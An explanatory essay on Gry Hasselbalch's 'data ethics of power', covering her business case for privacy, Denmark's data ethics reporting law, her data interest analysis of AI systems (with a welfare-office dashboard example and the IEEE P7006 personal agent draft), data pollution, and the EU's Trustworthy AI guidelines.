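# Gry Hasselbalch's data ethics of power

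## Data ethics, from business advantage to a question of power

Gry Hasselbalch is a Danish scholar who works on the ethics of data and artificial intelligence and has advised both the Danish government and the European Commission. She argues that data systems distribute power, strengthening some people and institutions and weakening others. Data ethics is the study and practice of what people should do with data beyond what the law requires. She thinks it should expose how data systems distribute power and shift that power towards human beings, and she calls this framework a data ethics of power.

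Hasselbalch has worked in the institutions she writes about. She told the journalist Tim Leffler, in *AI Must be Based on Human (s’) Rights*, that she and three other women founded the think tank DataEthics.eu in 2015, partly to show that European alternatives to services such as Gmail existed. In 2018 the Danish government made her one of the twelve members of its expert group on data ethics, and she also joined the European Commission's expert group on AI, as she discloses in *Making sense of data ethics* (2019). She defended her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen on 13 April 2021, according to DataEthics.eu's *Data Ethics of Power*, and turned the thesis into a book of the same name.

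Three ideas run through all of this work. Datafication means turning things, people and events into data that computers can store and compare. The Portuguese company Movvo, for example, put antennas in shopping areas and recorded how customers' phones moved between the shops. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, meaning data about identifiable people. It has applied since May 2018 and requires organisations to have a specific purpose and a legal ground, such as consent, before they process such data. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, laws, institutions and habits that shape it and are shaped by it. Movvo's system includes the antennas, the retailers who buy the results, the privacy seal the company obtained to reassure the public, and the law that lets it collect the signals.

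### The business case

*Data Ethics: The New Competitive Advantage* (2016), which Hasselbalch wrote with her DataEthics.eu co-founder Pernille Tranberg, addressed companies. It begins by arguing that companies could legally use data in far more ways than served the individuals concerned. Obeying the law therefore did not make a company's conduct acceptable to the people whose data it held, and those people had begun to notice. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data on foreign citizens through nine large American internet companies. That year DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not identify its users, gained 50 percent more users, and weekly sales of Silent Circle's encryption tools grew by 400 percent.

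The two authors therefore concluded that a company that collects only the data it needs, explains what it does and builds privacy into its products will earn the trust of people who distrust its competitors, and that this trust will bring customers. They compared data ethics with environmental responsibility, which many companies had once dismissed but which had since become a demand of investors, a legal requirement and a market. They expected data ethics to go the same way, but much faster. Until then, they warned, privacy would be for the elite, who could pay for it.

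The argument is weak where it assumes that distrust will bring customers to honest companies. Growth rates mean little without the size of the base, and the same book counts Google and Facebook, which made their money from tracking, among the most lucrative online companies in the world. Its more than 50 examples of good practice are meant to inspire, and the authors say they neither endorse nor compare the companies. Customers may also be unable to tell honest companies from what one chapter title calls "Privacy Charlatans", in which case the honest companies lose much of their reward.

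Later evidence on whether privacy pays comes mostly from companies' own estimates. The consultancy Rambøll's *Danske virksomheders arbejde med dataetik* (2020), a survey for the Danish Business Authority, found that most of the companies it covered worked with data ethics and saw business potential in it. In DataEthics.eu's *Responsible Use of Data Brings Benefits for Danish Companies*, 56 percent of small and medium-sized firms estimated that showing customers how they work with data ethics strengthened their business. More firms, 63 percent, said this of complying with data protection law, which complicates the argument for going beyond the law. The estimates may also be biased, because managers who have spent money on data ethics have some reason to believe it was well spent.

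Evidence from large platforms suggests the opposite. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, a review of how technology companies practise ethics, reports that the share prices of Facebook and Twitter fell quickly after efforts to improve privacy and curb disinformation. He also cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which staff responsible for ethics assumed that "market success trumps ethics". Together, these findings suggest that privacy can be profitable for a firm that sells privacy but will usually reduce the profits of a firm that sells advertising. The 2016 argument is therefore strongest for the firms that least need persuading.

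Denmark tried the book's idea as public policy. In March 2018, the government appointed an expert group to recommend ways to turn responsible data sharing into a competitive advantage for the country. The group's report, *Data for the Benefit of the People*, includes sections on a data ethics oath, public procurement, and Denmark as a frontrunner in data ethics.

Parliament then added data ethics to accounting law. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2020), passed on 26 May 2020, requires a large company with a data ethics policy to describe the policy, and the company's work with data-ethical questions, in the management review of its annual report. A large company without a policy must explain why. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2021. One statement can cover a whole corporate group, and a subsidiary may omit its own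 if it says where the parent company has published one. The OECD, in *Denmark*, describes this as presumably the first law of its kind in the world, intended to get the largest companies to reflect on how they use data. The section sets no standard for a good policy, so a company with a poor policy can still comply.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish agency for digital government, went through nearly 3,700 annual reports from 2022 and 2023 for *Dataetik i store danske virksomheder 2023* and used generative AI to sort the statements on data ethics. According to the method annex, *Bilag 1 datagrundlag metode prompt og valideringsresultater*, the agency first ran a keyword search to save computing power. That search would have missed a company that wrote about treating customers' data fairly but never used a term like "data ethics". More importantly, the analysis measures only what companies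 write, so it can't show whether any of them now collects less data or whether any customer has noticed a difference.

In 2025 the insurers' association Forsikring & Pension asked the government to exempt companies that already report on sustainability from the data ethics statement, because it found reporting on data ethics under two sets of rules burdensome. The business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet) replied in its *Høringsnotat vedrørende lovforslag om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2025) that the requirement was a special Danish rule and that it would look at the request when it adapted Danish law to the EU's coming simplification of sustainability reporting. A draft law for that simplification was in consultation in August 2026 and was expected to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the farm and food lobby Landbrug & Fødevarer's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af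 årsregnskabsloven* (2026).

The comparison with environmental reporting held up in one respect, because data ethics became a legal requirement in one country within five years of the book. The insurers had a fair complaint about duplication, but their request fits the rest of the argument badly, because companies do not usually ask to stop publicizing a strength.

### From privacy to power

By then Hasselbalch was talking about data ethics instead of individual privacy. She told Leffler that she made the change because the larger problem was the influence of companies such as Facebook and Google on democracy, and the dependence of whole states on their platforms.

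Hasselbalch set out the new position in her 2019 article. She read policy reports and public statements from 2015 to 2018, took part in the meetings where officials debated data ethics, and drew on nine anonymous sources: two policy advisers, four officers of European institutions, a data protection commissioner, a country's representative at the Council of Europe and a parliamentarian. She withheld their names to limit the influence of their employers' interests on their accounts. Her seats on the committees gave her access few researchers get, but also made her a party to the negotiations she describes. None of the nine represented a company, so the article presents industry's interests largely as the people who regulate it see them.

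Hasselbalch finds that committees, guidelines and debates on data ethics are spaces of negotiation, in which groups with different interests contest what data ethics means. To explain why they appeared when they did, she draws on the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums", situations that no existing rule fits, and that people must then work out what they value. More groups became involved in European data protection law over time. Privacy experts and national data protection commissioners drew up the EU's 1995 directive without the involvement of business. After the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, American industry representatives, consumer organisations and civil liberties groups took part, and observers described it as one of the most lobbied laws in the EU's history. An adviser to a member of the European Parliament told her that a conflict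 of interest is "when you start looking at the values". After lawmakers settled the text, the conflict over values continued in the ethics committees.

Gry Hasselbalch defines the data ethics of power as a framework for action that makes visible the power relations built into a society organised around big data. It also points to designs, business practices, policies and cultural habits that would distribute power in favour of human beings. In October 2018, she sat in a working group that argued at length over whether to use Google Docs for its own drafts. Some members wanted an official position because they doubted that Google complied with European data protection law. Another member lost patience and exclaimed that "these are just tools!", a view Hasselbalch rejects.

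Hasselbalch's definition draws mostly on two thinkers. One is the political theorist Langdon Winner, from whom she takes the idea that artefacts have politics, meaning that a design can settle who gains authority and who loses it before anyone uses the thing. Her example is the programming interfaces that gave outside developers access to Facebook's user data. Facebook had designed them to track users and share data in bulk with third parties, so they were working as designed when the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica ended up with information on millions of people. Hasselbalch adds that design is only part of the explanation, because technical problems are bound up with economic and political ones. For example, an engineer could close the interfaces without changing the business model that gave Facebook a reason to open them.

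Older accounts of surveillance focused mainly on the state, but the surveillance scholar David Lyon also counts companies among the powerful, and Hasselbalch follows him. Lyon called for an ethics of big data practices that would renegotiate an unequal distribution of power. Companies gain power through informational asymmetry, because they know a great deal about individuals, who know very little about them. The Snowden documents show why Hasselbalch considers both states and companies, since the American state carried out part of its surveillance through companies whose services people used to talk to their friends.

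*Data Ethics of Power* (2021) extends the analysis to big data and AI as infrastructures, with a chapter on the data interests of different parties. Hasselbalch compares these infrastructures with roads, which open some routes and close others for everyone who has to travel. The book's central thesis is that data ethics is itself a form of power as well as being about power, because whoever defines the ethical problem has a large say in the solution. This applies to governments, companies and experts, including Hasselbalch herself. She concludes that guidelines and programmed rules will not be enough, and that data ethics has to become a culture that people practise in daily life.

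### Paris and Detroit

Hasselbalch introduces the thesis with two scenes, which DataEthics.eu quotes. In the first, a world-famous philosopher of Jewish descent went to a Paris police station to register under new antisemitic laws. The description fits Henri Bergson, whose ideas she draws on. The second took place eighty years later, in 2020, when police in Detroit arrested a man in front of his house for a crime he had not committed, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face with a criminal's.

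The register in Paris worked as the regime intended, so better data would not have helped the philosopher. He supplied the data himself, and he knew who wanted it and under what law. The power came from the law, and the register made it enforceable, because police needed a list to single people out.

It would have helped the man in Detroit. No law marked him out. Software returned a false match, and officers treated it as grounds for an arrest before he could contest it. He was harmed without anyone needing to wish him ill. The second case adds to the first by showing that data systems can exercise power over a person without a persecutor, which makes it hard to say who should answer for the result. Hasselbalch writes that people are now "submerged in socio-technical data systems of power", whereas the philosopher faced a single regime and its register.

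The Paris case shows that accurate records serve a persecuting state very well, so more accurate software, the remedy the arrest alone might suggest, is not enough. Both stories end with the police, however, so they illustrate little about corporate power, a theme Hasselbalch takes from Lyon.

### Is it only talk?

Critics of data ethics accuse it of ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible or to avoid binding rules. In one set of 36 prominent documents on AI principles, the number published per year rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Green argues that the principles were too abstract to guide particular decisions and that company ethics boards lacked the authority to veto projects. Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, a technology central to its business. Green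 also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, a former student at the MIT Media Lab, who wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" was aligned with a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Safiya Noble, who later sat on the committee for Hasselbalch's doctorate, called Ochigame's article "all the way correct".

Hasselbalch accepts much of this. She says data ethics is in crisis because companies and governments have used it as "a sweet cover" for bad practice. She blames a view of ethics as an organisation's moral duty to solve a specific problem, which lets the organisation choose the problem. Someone applying a data ethics of power would ask who made that choice and what it left out. In 2019 she had also insisted that ethics initiatives complement laws such as the GDPR rather than replace them.

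Hasselbalch's reply explains how ethics washing works but does less to prevent it. Her assurance does not settle the dispute over whether talk of ethics complements law or displaces it. Denmark offers her some support, because an official debate on ethics there preceded a legal duty. But a company can meet that duty by explaining why it has no policy, so the duty would not hinder a company bent on ethics washing. Green's view is close to hers. He calls tech ethics "a terrain of contestation" in which the question is who gets to define ethics, but he is more pessimistic about who will win, because technology companies fund so much of the research and so many of the conferences.

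Policymakers also object that if data ethics is an endless negotiation, an official drafting a law has nothing to act on. Hasselbalch anticipates the complaint that her approach is futile. She answers that it forces participants to declare their starting values and interests, and that open negotiation leads to better action than negotiation in which everybody claims to be neutral. She mentions a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions as one possible aim of such action. Her answer is fair but incomplete. An official who knows that an insurer wants health data for pricing, and that patients want it for treatment, understands the dispute better than one who has only read a list of principles. But the official must still decide whose interest should give way. Hasselbalch's preference for a human-centric distribution of power gives some direction, but it helps little when there are human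 interests on both sides.

In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, Angela Daly, Kate Devitt and Monique Mann (2021) argue that the debate should drop the word "ethics", which they consider too tarnished to reclaim, and turn to political economy, meaning who owns and pays for AI and who profits from it. An AI system can be fair, traceable and reliable, and so pass most ethical checklists, while the organisation that runs it does harm. They do not trust law as such either, because binding rules can also protect bad practice, which they call "law washing". Their alternative, Good Data, is based on community, rights, usability and politics. Communities would control their own data and use it to challenge the existing order, and AI systems would be judged by whether they increase the power of the most marginalised. The authors suspect that the best version of Good Data may require replacing neoliberal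 capitalism.

Much of this is compatible with Hasselbalch, and both sides cite Winner. They differ over who should benefit and by what means. Daly and colleagues name the people who should gain power, whereas "the human being" in Hasselbalch's definition covers the shareholder as well as the man in Detroit. They also include the environmental harm AI causes, which a human-centric definition can easily miss. On Hasselbalch's side, Green warns critics against leaving ethics to the companies, because moral philosophy can do much to strengthen the critics' own arguments. A community that controls its data will still disagree about what to do with it, whether or not it uses the word "ethics". Hasselbalch is more convincing on vocabulary, but Daly and colleagues are more convincing on ownership, which her account of negotiation treats too lightly given that the parties start with unequal means.

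### Customers and everyone else

*The New Competitive Advantage* (2016) has more in common with Hasselbalch's 2021 position than the titles suggest. The book already called data a new type of power and promised to "make the invisible visible". It divided responsibility between regulators, individuals and businesses, so it never claimed that the market would be enough. In 2019 Hasselbalch quoted it with approval and still listed new kinds of business among the signs of change. The two positions are compatible as long as commercial advantage is one means among several.

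The 2016 book and Hasselbalch's later analysis conflict over what moves power. In the book, the pressure comes from consumers, and a company adopts data ethics because it is profitable. In her later analysis, a company that presents itself as ethical also claims the authority to define ethics, and its customers choose among options that the infrastructure has already narrowed. A company that adopts data ethics for profit also has a reason to drop it when the profit goes. The book proposed that companies ask of any use of data, "Is this something I myself would accept as a consumer?" The man in Detroit was not a consumer of the system that identified him, so he could not take his business elsewhere.

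## Data interests, a method for asking whom an AI system serves

An official who wants to follow Hasselbalch's advice first has to find out who stands to gain or lose from a system. Hasselbalch's *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives a method for this. A data interest is a stake that a person, company, state or other party has in how people collect, see and use data. Hasselbalch looks for these stakes in a system's data design, the choices about which data goes in, who can see it and what the system does with it. Different choices would serve different parties, so she asks whether another design would serve human beings better.

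### Delegating to an agent

Hasselbalch compares AI systems with estate agents. Someone selling a flat (the "principal" in economics) usually lets an agent negotiate. The agent tends to know more about the market and the offers than the seller does, an informational asymmetry like the one between companies and the people whose data they hold. An agent who wants a quick commission can advise the seller to take a low offer, and the seller may never find out.

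Hasselbalch argues that people now delegate decisions to AI systems, much as citizens delegate them to a government that acts as their agent. She calls such a system a "moral agent" only because people have given it decisions that affect others. She doesn't think it can make moral decisions on its own. The people who design its data have already decided whose interests take priority.

The comparison fits less well for the people who most need protection. A seller chooses an estate agent and can dismiss a bad one, but a benefit claimant doesn't choose the software that scores her claim. The welfare office chooses it, and the office should be acting for the public, including claimants. Delegation therefore happens twice, and the claimant can't easily dismiss either agent.

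Hasselbalch's interest in design comes partly from value sensitive design, a method the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed in the 1990s. Designers who use it work out whom a technology affects and what those people value, and then design the technology to resolve conflicts between those values. For example, if an app threatens its users' privacy, they build a version that collects less data.

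Hasselbalch keeps this step but, as with Facebook's programming interfaces, thinks design is only part of the explanation. In another of her examples, researchers found that a language-processing method used in search engines grouped words like "architect" and "philosopher" with men, and "receptionist" and "nanny" with women. An employer searching for candidates may therefore get a skewed list. An engineer can correct the model, but the bias came from news articles, employers trust the list as objective, and regulators decide how strictly to enforce discrimination law. A better design doesn't change these conditions, so Hasselbalch wants ethical governance to cover them as well.

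### Five sets of questions

Hasselbalch drew her questions from the ethics guidelines that the EU's expert group on AI published in 2019. The guidelines don't discuss data interests as such, so she analysed their metaphors for data. Words like "gathered" and "extracted", for instance, describe data as a resource, while a warning that criminals can "poison" data describes it as a risk. She compared the metaphors with common ones in public debate and sorted the text into five clusters. In each cluster she looked for the interests at stake, the conflicts between them and the guidelines' attempts to balance them.

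| Cluster | Hasselbalch's questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Data as resource | Who supplies the data, and who wants it? Who gets it, and how do human beings benefit? |
| Data as power | Who gains or loses power through the data? Does the design give people more control, and does it resolve conflicts in their favour? |
| Data as regulator | Whose interests will the law serve in practice? Does the design advance the law's values or barely comply with it? |
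| Data as eyes (or "vision") | Can the people involved see what happens to the data and what follows from it? What data did the system learn from, and how does it act on that data? |
| Data as risk | Whom could the design harm? Who wants to manage that risk, and does protecting human beings come first? |

The clusters overlap. Hasselbalch says that "resource" and "power" are closely connected, and under both "power" and "regulator" she cites the same sentence from the guidelines, about people needing information to contest a decision. Another reader might have found four metaphors or seven. She also belonged to the group that wrote the guidelines, which already put human beings first, so the analysis was unlikely to produce questions that favoured anyone else. The questions are no less useful as prompts for these reasons, but there is little reason to think that they cover everything.

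### The welfare office's dashboard

Hasselbalch imagines an AI system that analyses data about people on welfare benefits. It gives social workers a dashboard with general statistics, fraud detection and a risk score for each person, but shows the claimants nothing. She uses the case only to illustrate "data as eyes", but her other questions also apply.

The resource here is the data claimants supply about their income, rent, health and household. The office wants it to control spending and work faster, and the software company wants it to improve its product. If the company runs the system on Amazon's or Google's cloud, it also has to trust them with the data, a problem Hasselbalch raises for AI developers in general. Claimants benefit when the data gets them the right payment quickly. They have less to gain if the office reads their social media to check whether they live alone. Hasselbalch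 describes a similar conflict at work, where an employer may want employees' social media data to predict who is looking for another job.

The questions about power concern what each side can do with the score. A caseworker can use it as a reason to suspend a payment, while the claimant can't contest a number she has never seen. Outsiders may not be able to check it either. Hasselbalch recalls that journalists at ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made it, gave them the basics of the formula but not the specific calculations, which it said were proprietary. A welfare office that bought software on similar terms might be unable to explain a score.

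The GDPR gives claimants some help by letting them ask to see and correct data about themselves. An office can usually comply by sending a copy within a month to anyone who asks. It could also show every claimant her file online, with a button for reporting mistakes. Both designs can be lawful, but claimants are more likely to catch an error in the online file before it makes them miss a rent payment. Hasselbalch has this difference in mind when she asks whether a design barely complies.

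Hasselbalch's own analysis treats data as eyes. In the original design, she says, only the social worker and the institution have eyes. In her alternative, claimants can also access the data, add to it, correct it and adapt the services they receive. Suppose the system has counted a month's wages twice and flagged a claimant for hiding income. With the original dashboard, she may learn of this only when her payments stop, but with the redesign she can spot the duplicate and report it.

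Hasselbalch doesn't say whether claimants should also see their fraud scores. Seeing the score could help an honest claimant defend herself or show a dishonest one what triggers an investigation. Access also doesn't help much if nobody at the office has to respond to a claimant's correction, which is why she doesn't rely on design alone.

Finally, the two sides face different risks, with the office worried about false claims and the claimant about false accusations. Whoever sets the score that triggers an alarm chooses between these risks, because a lower threshold catches more fraud but also accuses more innocent people. Hasselbalch makes a similar point about end-to-end encryption, which keeps an individual's data safe but may seem dangerous to an anti-terror officer.

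Her discussion of Predictim, a real app for parents hiring babysitters, shows how much the result depends on who lists the interests. The app analysed babysitters' social media posts and gave parents a personality report with a risk score. The developers wanted social media data to improve their AI, and the parents wanted the report. The babysitters might have wanted to keep their posts private, or at least to read the report, which only the parents could see. Facebook and Twitter had their own interest in the data and banned the app. Hasselbalch thinks Predictim's chief executive ignored growing public concern about such uses of data by saying that "everyone looks people up on social media".

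Her list leaves out the children, although their safety is the main reason to check a babysitter. Adding them would change the question from whose privacy matters to whether the score works. It wouldn't justify the app, because a score that can't predict harm doesn't protect any child. The ban may have helped the babysitters, but the platforms decided to impose it.

### An AI agent that works for its user

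Hasselbalch's example of a design that puts the individual first is P7006, a draft standard for personal AI agents from the IEEE, an engineering association that develops technical standards. She discloses that she was vice chair of the working group. The project request, IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), describes an AI whose "inputs, learning, ethics, rules and values" individuals would control. The AI would represent its user in decisions made between machines. DataEthics.eu's *IEEE New Standards Project* adds that such agents could provide data vaults that let people access and control their personal information.

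Hasselbalch examines the draft principles with her clusters in mind. Under these principles, the individual maintains the data, and the agent never becomes fully independent of its user. A "Kill Switch" lets the user halt or reverse what the agent does. Every decision leaves a human-readable record, which includes information about third parties who influenced it. Users can change their privacy settings to suit the occasion, and the agent should protect them from physical, emotional and cognitive harm.

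This shows that engineers can turn her questions into requirements, but it is a weak test of her method. The working group had set out to put the individual first, so it had settled the hardest question before the analysis began. Hasselbalch also notes that the principles were incomplete and open to revision.

The IEEE had planned to complete the standard, P7006, by August 2018 but never finished it. On 9 November 2021, four months after Hasselbalch's article appeared, IEEE (2021) listed it among its withdrawn projects without giving a reason. A later IEEE list of AI standards includes 7005 and 7007 but not 7006.

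A separate project got further, and in January 2026 IEEE (2026) published a standard that lets people offer their own privacy terms to websites, applications and AI agents. A person picks from standard agreements kept by an independent non-business body, and both sides keep a record of what they agreed. This changes who proposes the terms, which is a question of power in Hasselbalch's sense. But a company can still refuse, and the standard doesn't cover bargaining over the terms. IEEE is also working on another standard that concerns AI agents, the *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), but its short description mentions commercial use and technical requirements rather than control by individuals.

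Today's commercial AI agents seem to meet the P7006 principles only in part. Users can usually stop an agent mid-task and see at least some of the steps it took. But stopping it doesn't recall an email it has already sent, and a list of steps doesn't fully explain why the model chose them. The biggest gap is in control, because the company trains the model and sets rules that users can't change. Some of those rules protect other people, such as those against helping with cyberattacks. A standard that let every user decide an agent's ethics would have needed a way to deal with users whose ethics are bad.

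### Data pollution

In her work on "data pollution", Hasselbalch also considers people who have a stake in data but neither supply nor use it. She set out the idea in a 2022 white paper and took it further in a 2025 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, with Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of AI at the University of Bonn. They use the term for the harm that producing, storing and processing data does to natural, social and personal environments.

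In 2006, the security expert Bruce Schneier, writing about privacy, called data "the pollution problem of the information age." The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar later argued that the damage extends to social institutions and public interests, and proposed something like an environmental law for data. The comparison with pollution shows the limits of consent. Someone who shares her data can't consent for everyone the resulting system will affect, just as a factory's customers can't consent to smoke on behalf of the people who live downwind.

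The pollution is also physical. Data centres need land, water and electricity, and their hardware is made from mined materials and ends up as electronic waste. Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe point out that the miners and the people who live beside the waste have no voice in debates about AI. They also cite a 2019 study which found that training and tuning a large language-processing model emitted about seven times as much carbon as an average person does in a year. AI models have grown much larger since then, so the figure is a poor guide to present emissions. The IEEE now has a project, P7100, on how to measure the environmental impact of AI systems.

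These interests sometimes align with those in Hasselbalch's earlier analysis and sometimes conflict with them. If the welfare office deletes old files, it protects claimants' privacy and saves a little electricity. Keeping a readable record of every decision also protects claimants, but it takes up storage. The extra storage is trivial for one office, though less so for a whole industry.

The two authors look at individual designers, institutions and world politics to find out why a cleaner design loses. A developer in Argentina may depend on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, which limits her choices whatever her values are. Companies and governments decide which interests come first when they put laws and standards into practice, and states disagree about what the shared rules should be. Considering all three levels avoids blaming the developer too much or overlooking the choices she still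 has. The authors also warn that infrastructure built now may be hard to change later, even if it proves unsustainable.

This partly answers the complaint that a human-centric approach overlooks the environment. Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe want societies to treat the planet and future generations as equally important to protect, but they also aim for a human-centric distribution of power. Those aims can conflict when people alive today want cheap services that run on polluting infrastructure. Future generations can't join the negotiation, so someone with interests of their own has to speak for them.

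### When human interests conflict

Like Hasselbalch's account of negotiation, the method identifies interests but doesn't assign them weights. She does rank the human interest above commercial, state and scientific interests, which settles some disputes. For example, if a software company wants to reuse claimants' files to develop a product for insurers, the claimants' interests should come before the company's commercial interest.

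The ranking is less helpful when a state interest is also a human one. In Hasselbalch's account of the dashboard, controlling public resources is the institution's interest, so it would rank below the claimant's. But taxpayers provide the money, and honest claimants also suffer if fraud uses up the budget.

Suppose the office also uses the dashboard to identify children in danger at home. A parent has good reason to see the file and correct mistakes in it. A child may be safer if the parent doesn't know that a teacher has reported bruises. Both have a human interest in the data, so asking what benefits "the human being" doesn't tell the social worker what to do.

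In *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence*, Hasselbalch calls her approach a "compass", says that it isn't a comprehensive framework, and presents it as a complement to the law, not a replacement. This is a good answer to the complaint that the five clusters are incomplete, but a weaker one to the question of how to weigh competing interests, because a compass should at least give a direction, and here the parent's interest conflicts with the child's.

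A better defence is that looking for another design can sometimes remove the conflict. When a claimant corrects wages that the system counted twice, she keeps her benefits and the office avoids a pointless investigation, which is good for taxpayers too. In the child's case, a different design resolves only part of the conflict. The office could show the parent most of the file and withhold the teacher's report, but lawmakers or a court would still have to decide when the child's safety justifies withholding information from a parent.

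## The human-centric approach and the EU guidelines for Trustworthy AI

Hasselbalch ranks human interests above those of commerce, the state and science. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, of which she was a member, used the same ranking in the ethics guidelines it presented on 8 April 2019. The group called this the human-centric approach. It started from respect for human dignity and gave the human being "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. In *Culture by design*, her 2020 study of how the EU arrived at its position on AI, Hasselbalch takes this to mean that the individual's interests prevail over other interests in society.

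Most governments would agree that AI should benefit people, but a government can accept this and still sacrifice a few people's rights for a larger total benefit. If moral status is inalienable, it rules out some of these trade-offs, at least in principle.

### From three components to a checklist

The group defined Trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robust AI is technically reliable and suits the social setting in which people use it. For the ethical part, it chose four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can find out how a system reaches its decisions. The group then set seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises.

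| Requirement | What it involves, in short |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and control access |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation they understand |
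| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias and involve the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider society, future generations and other living beings |
| Accountability | Outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can get redress |

An assessment list turns each requirement into questions for the people who build or use AI. Organisations tested it from June to December 2019, and the group published a final version, with a prototype web tool, in July 2020. An official who applied it to the welfare dashboard in Hasselbalch's example would soon notice that claimants can't see their scores or contest them. But the office would be assessing itself, and it could ignore a bad result without penalty.

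The group gave the four principles equal rank. *Embedding artificial intelligence in society* (Borsci, Lehtola and colleagues, 2022) matches them with the seven requirements and finds that more requirements serve harm prevention and fairness than autonomy and explicability. It concludes that preventing harm implicitly takes priority when principles conflict. This is awkward for a human-centric approach, because a system can keep people safe while making their decisions for them.

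### Fifty-two authors

The Commission set up the group in June 2018. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, says it had two tasks, to write the guidelines and to make recommendations on policy and investment. Its 52 members came from industry, civil society and academia. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google and Airbus, or 26 including lobbying associations. The group also had four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

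The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. It also met representatives of the member states, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and could get input from the AI Alliance, an open online forum with over 2,700 members. Outsiders could comment, but the same 52 people revised the text.

During this work the title changed from "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI". A report on the September 2018 workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI still used "Trusted", but the group's December draft used "Trustworthy". Hasselbalch writes in a note to *Culture by design* that she suggested the change after a conversation with Sille Obelitz Søe, who works on the philosophy of information at the University of Copenhagen.

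*Why trust in AI is not enough* (Hasselbalch and Søe, 2019) explains why the word "trustworthy" mattered. Trust is an attitude, like hope or belief, and a company can win it with good public relations. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or company being trusted, who must be competent to do what others trust them to do and committed to doing it. People trusted Facebook with their data even though it was not trustworthy. A policy for "trusted" AI could therefore succeed by changing the public's feelings, whereas a policy for "trustworthy" AI has to change companies' products and business models. Hasselbalch and Søe also argue that distrust can be healthy, because it leads people to examine bad practices.

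Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and another member of the group, also thought the new title was wrong. He argued that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense" because only human beings can be trustworthy, and that an unethical government with robust AI will be better at behaving unethically. Hasselbalch and Søe had allowed that people might "delegate" trustworthiness to a system, but did not explain how. *Keep trusting!* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) defends the term but describes a dilemma. If trusting a system only means expecting it to work, "trustworthy" adds little to "reliable", but if trust requires goodwill, no machine can be trustworthy.

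Even if the term "trustworthy AI" makes sense, it may draw attention to the wrong thing. The Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data, points out that nobody talks about a "trustworthy plane", because passengers rely on a system of oversight around the aircraft. It finds that most of the guidelines' seven requirements concern oversight and accountability, while the name emphasises the tool. Hasselbalch and Søe wanted to direct attention to developers and companies, which the requirements do better than the name.

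### Building values into technology

In *Culture by design*, Hasselbalch treats the guidelines as part of a larger effort to build European values into AI. She borrows her theory from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electric power systems spread. Hughes argued that a large technical system gains momentum from the manufacturers, banks, laboratories, regulators and others who have invested in it, and that competing approaches must then adapt or disappear. Stating goals therefore matters more while a system is young. Hasselbalch thinks AI in European society was still young in 2018 and 2019, and that EU officials and experts were trying to set its direction. She draws on policy documents, minutes and her own part in the work.

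Hasselbalch uses "culture" to mean the shared knowledge, habits and values that people bring to technology, including those they no longer notice. A data scientist who sorts people into categories usually takes some of the categories for granted, and the system then applies them to everyone. She calls AI "data culture in code", and divides the culture that the EU tried to make explicit into four components.

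The cultural context is the contest over who directs the momentum. At the group's first meeting, a Commission representative said that "AI cannot be imposed on us". That October in Helsinki, Commissioner Mariya Gabriel told a public forum that everyone had a part in defining a European vision for AI. The press release for the forum emphasised competitiveness, and the group later said in its recommendations that AI could boost growth in European economic activity by close to 20 percent by 2030. So the EU wanted to change the direction of the race and to do well in it.

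The cultural foundation consists of values and the laws that express them, chiefly the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR. The human-centric approach was supposed to settle conflicts between these values and the demands of AI. For example, the group proposed keeping humans "in the loop" where automation threatened jobs, and favouring AI trained on non-personal data where the amount of data AI requires threatened privacy. The second proposal helps a factory that trains a model on readings from its machines, but not a welfare office, which needs data about people.

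Hasselbalch's third component, the technological data culture, covers the skills and methods of the people who build AI. It includes the assessment list and the group's proposals for better AI education and for public bodies to use their purchasing power. She considers this the most distinctive part of the European approach. The guidelines' practical instructions for developers were more unusual than their values, which were hardly unique to Europe. A few months after the guidelines appeared, 42 countries adopted OECD principles for trustworthy AI.

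Finally, the cultural data space is the infrastructure that stores and moves data. The group wanted Europe to treat its data-sharing infrastructure as a public utility, and it warned about dependence on foreign providers and the lack of a strong European cloud. A developer can follow the whole assessment list and still run the system on an American company's servers, which leaves that company with some of the power. Of the four components, this one is closest to Hasselbalch's original concern about dependence on large platforms.

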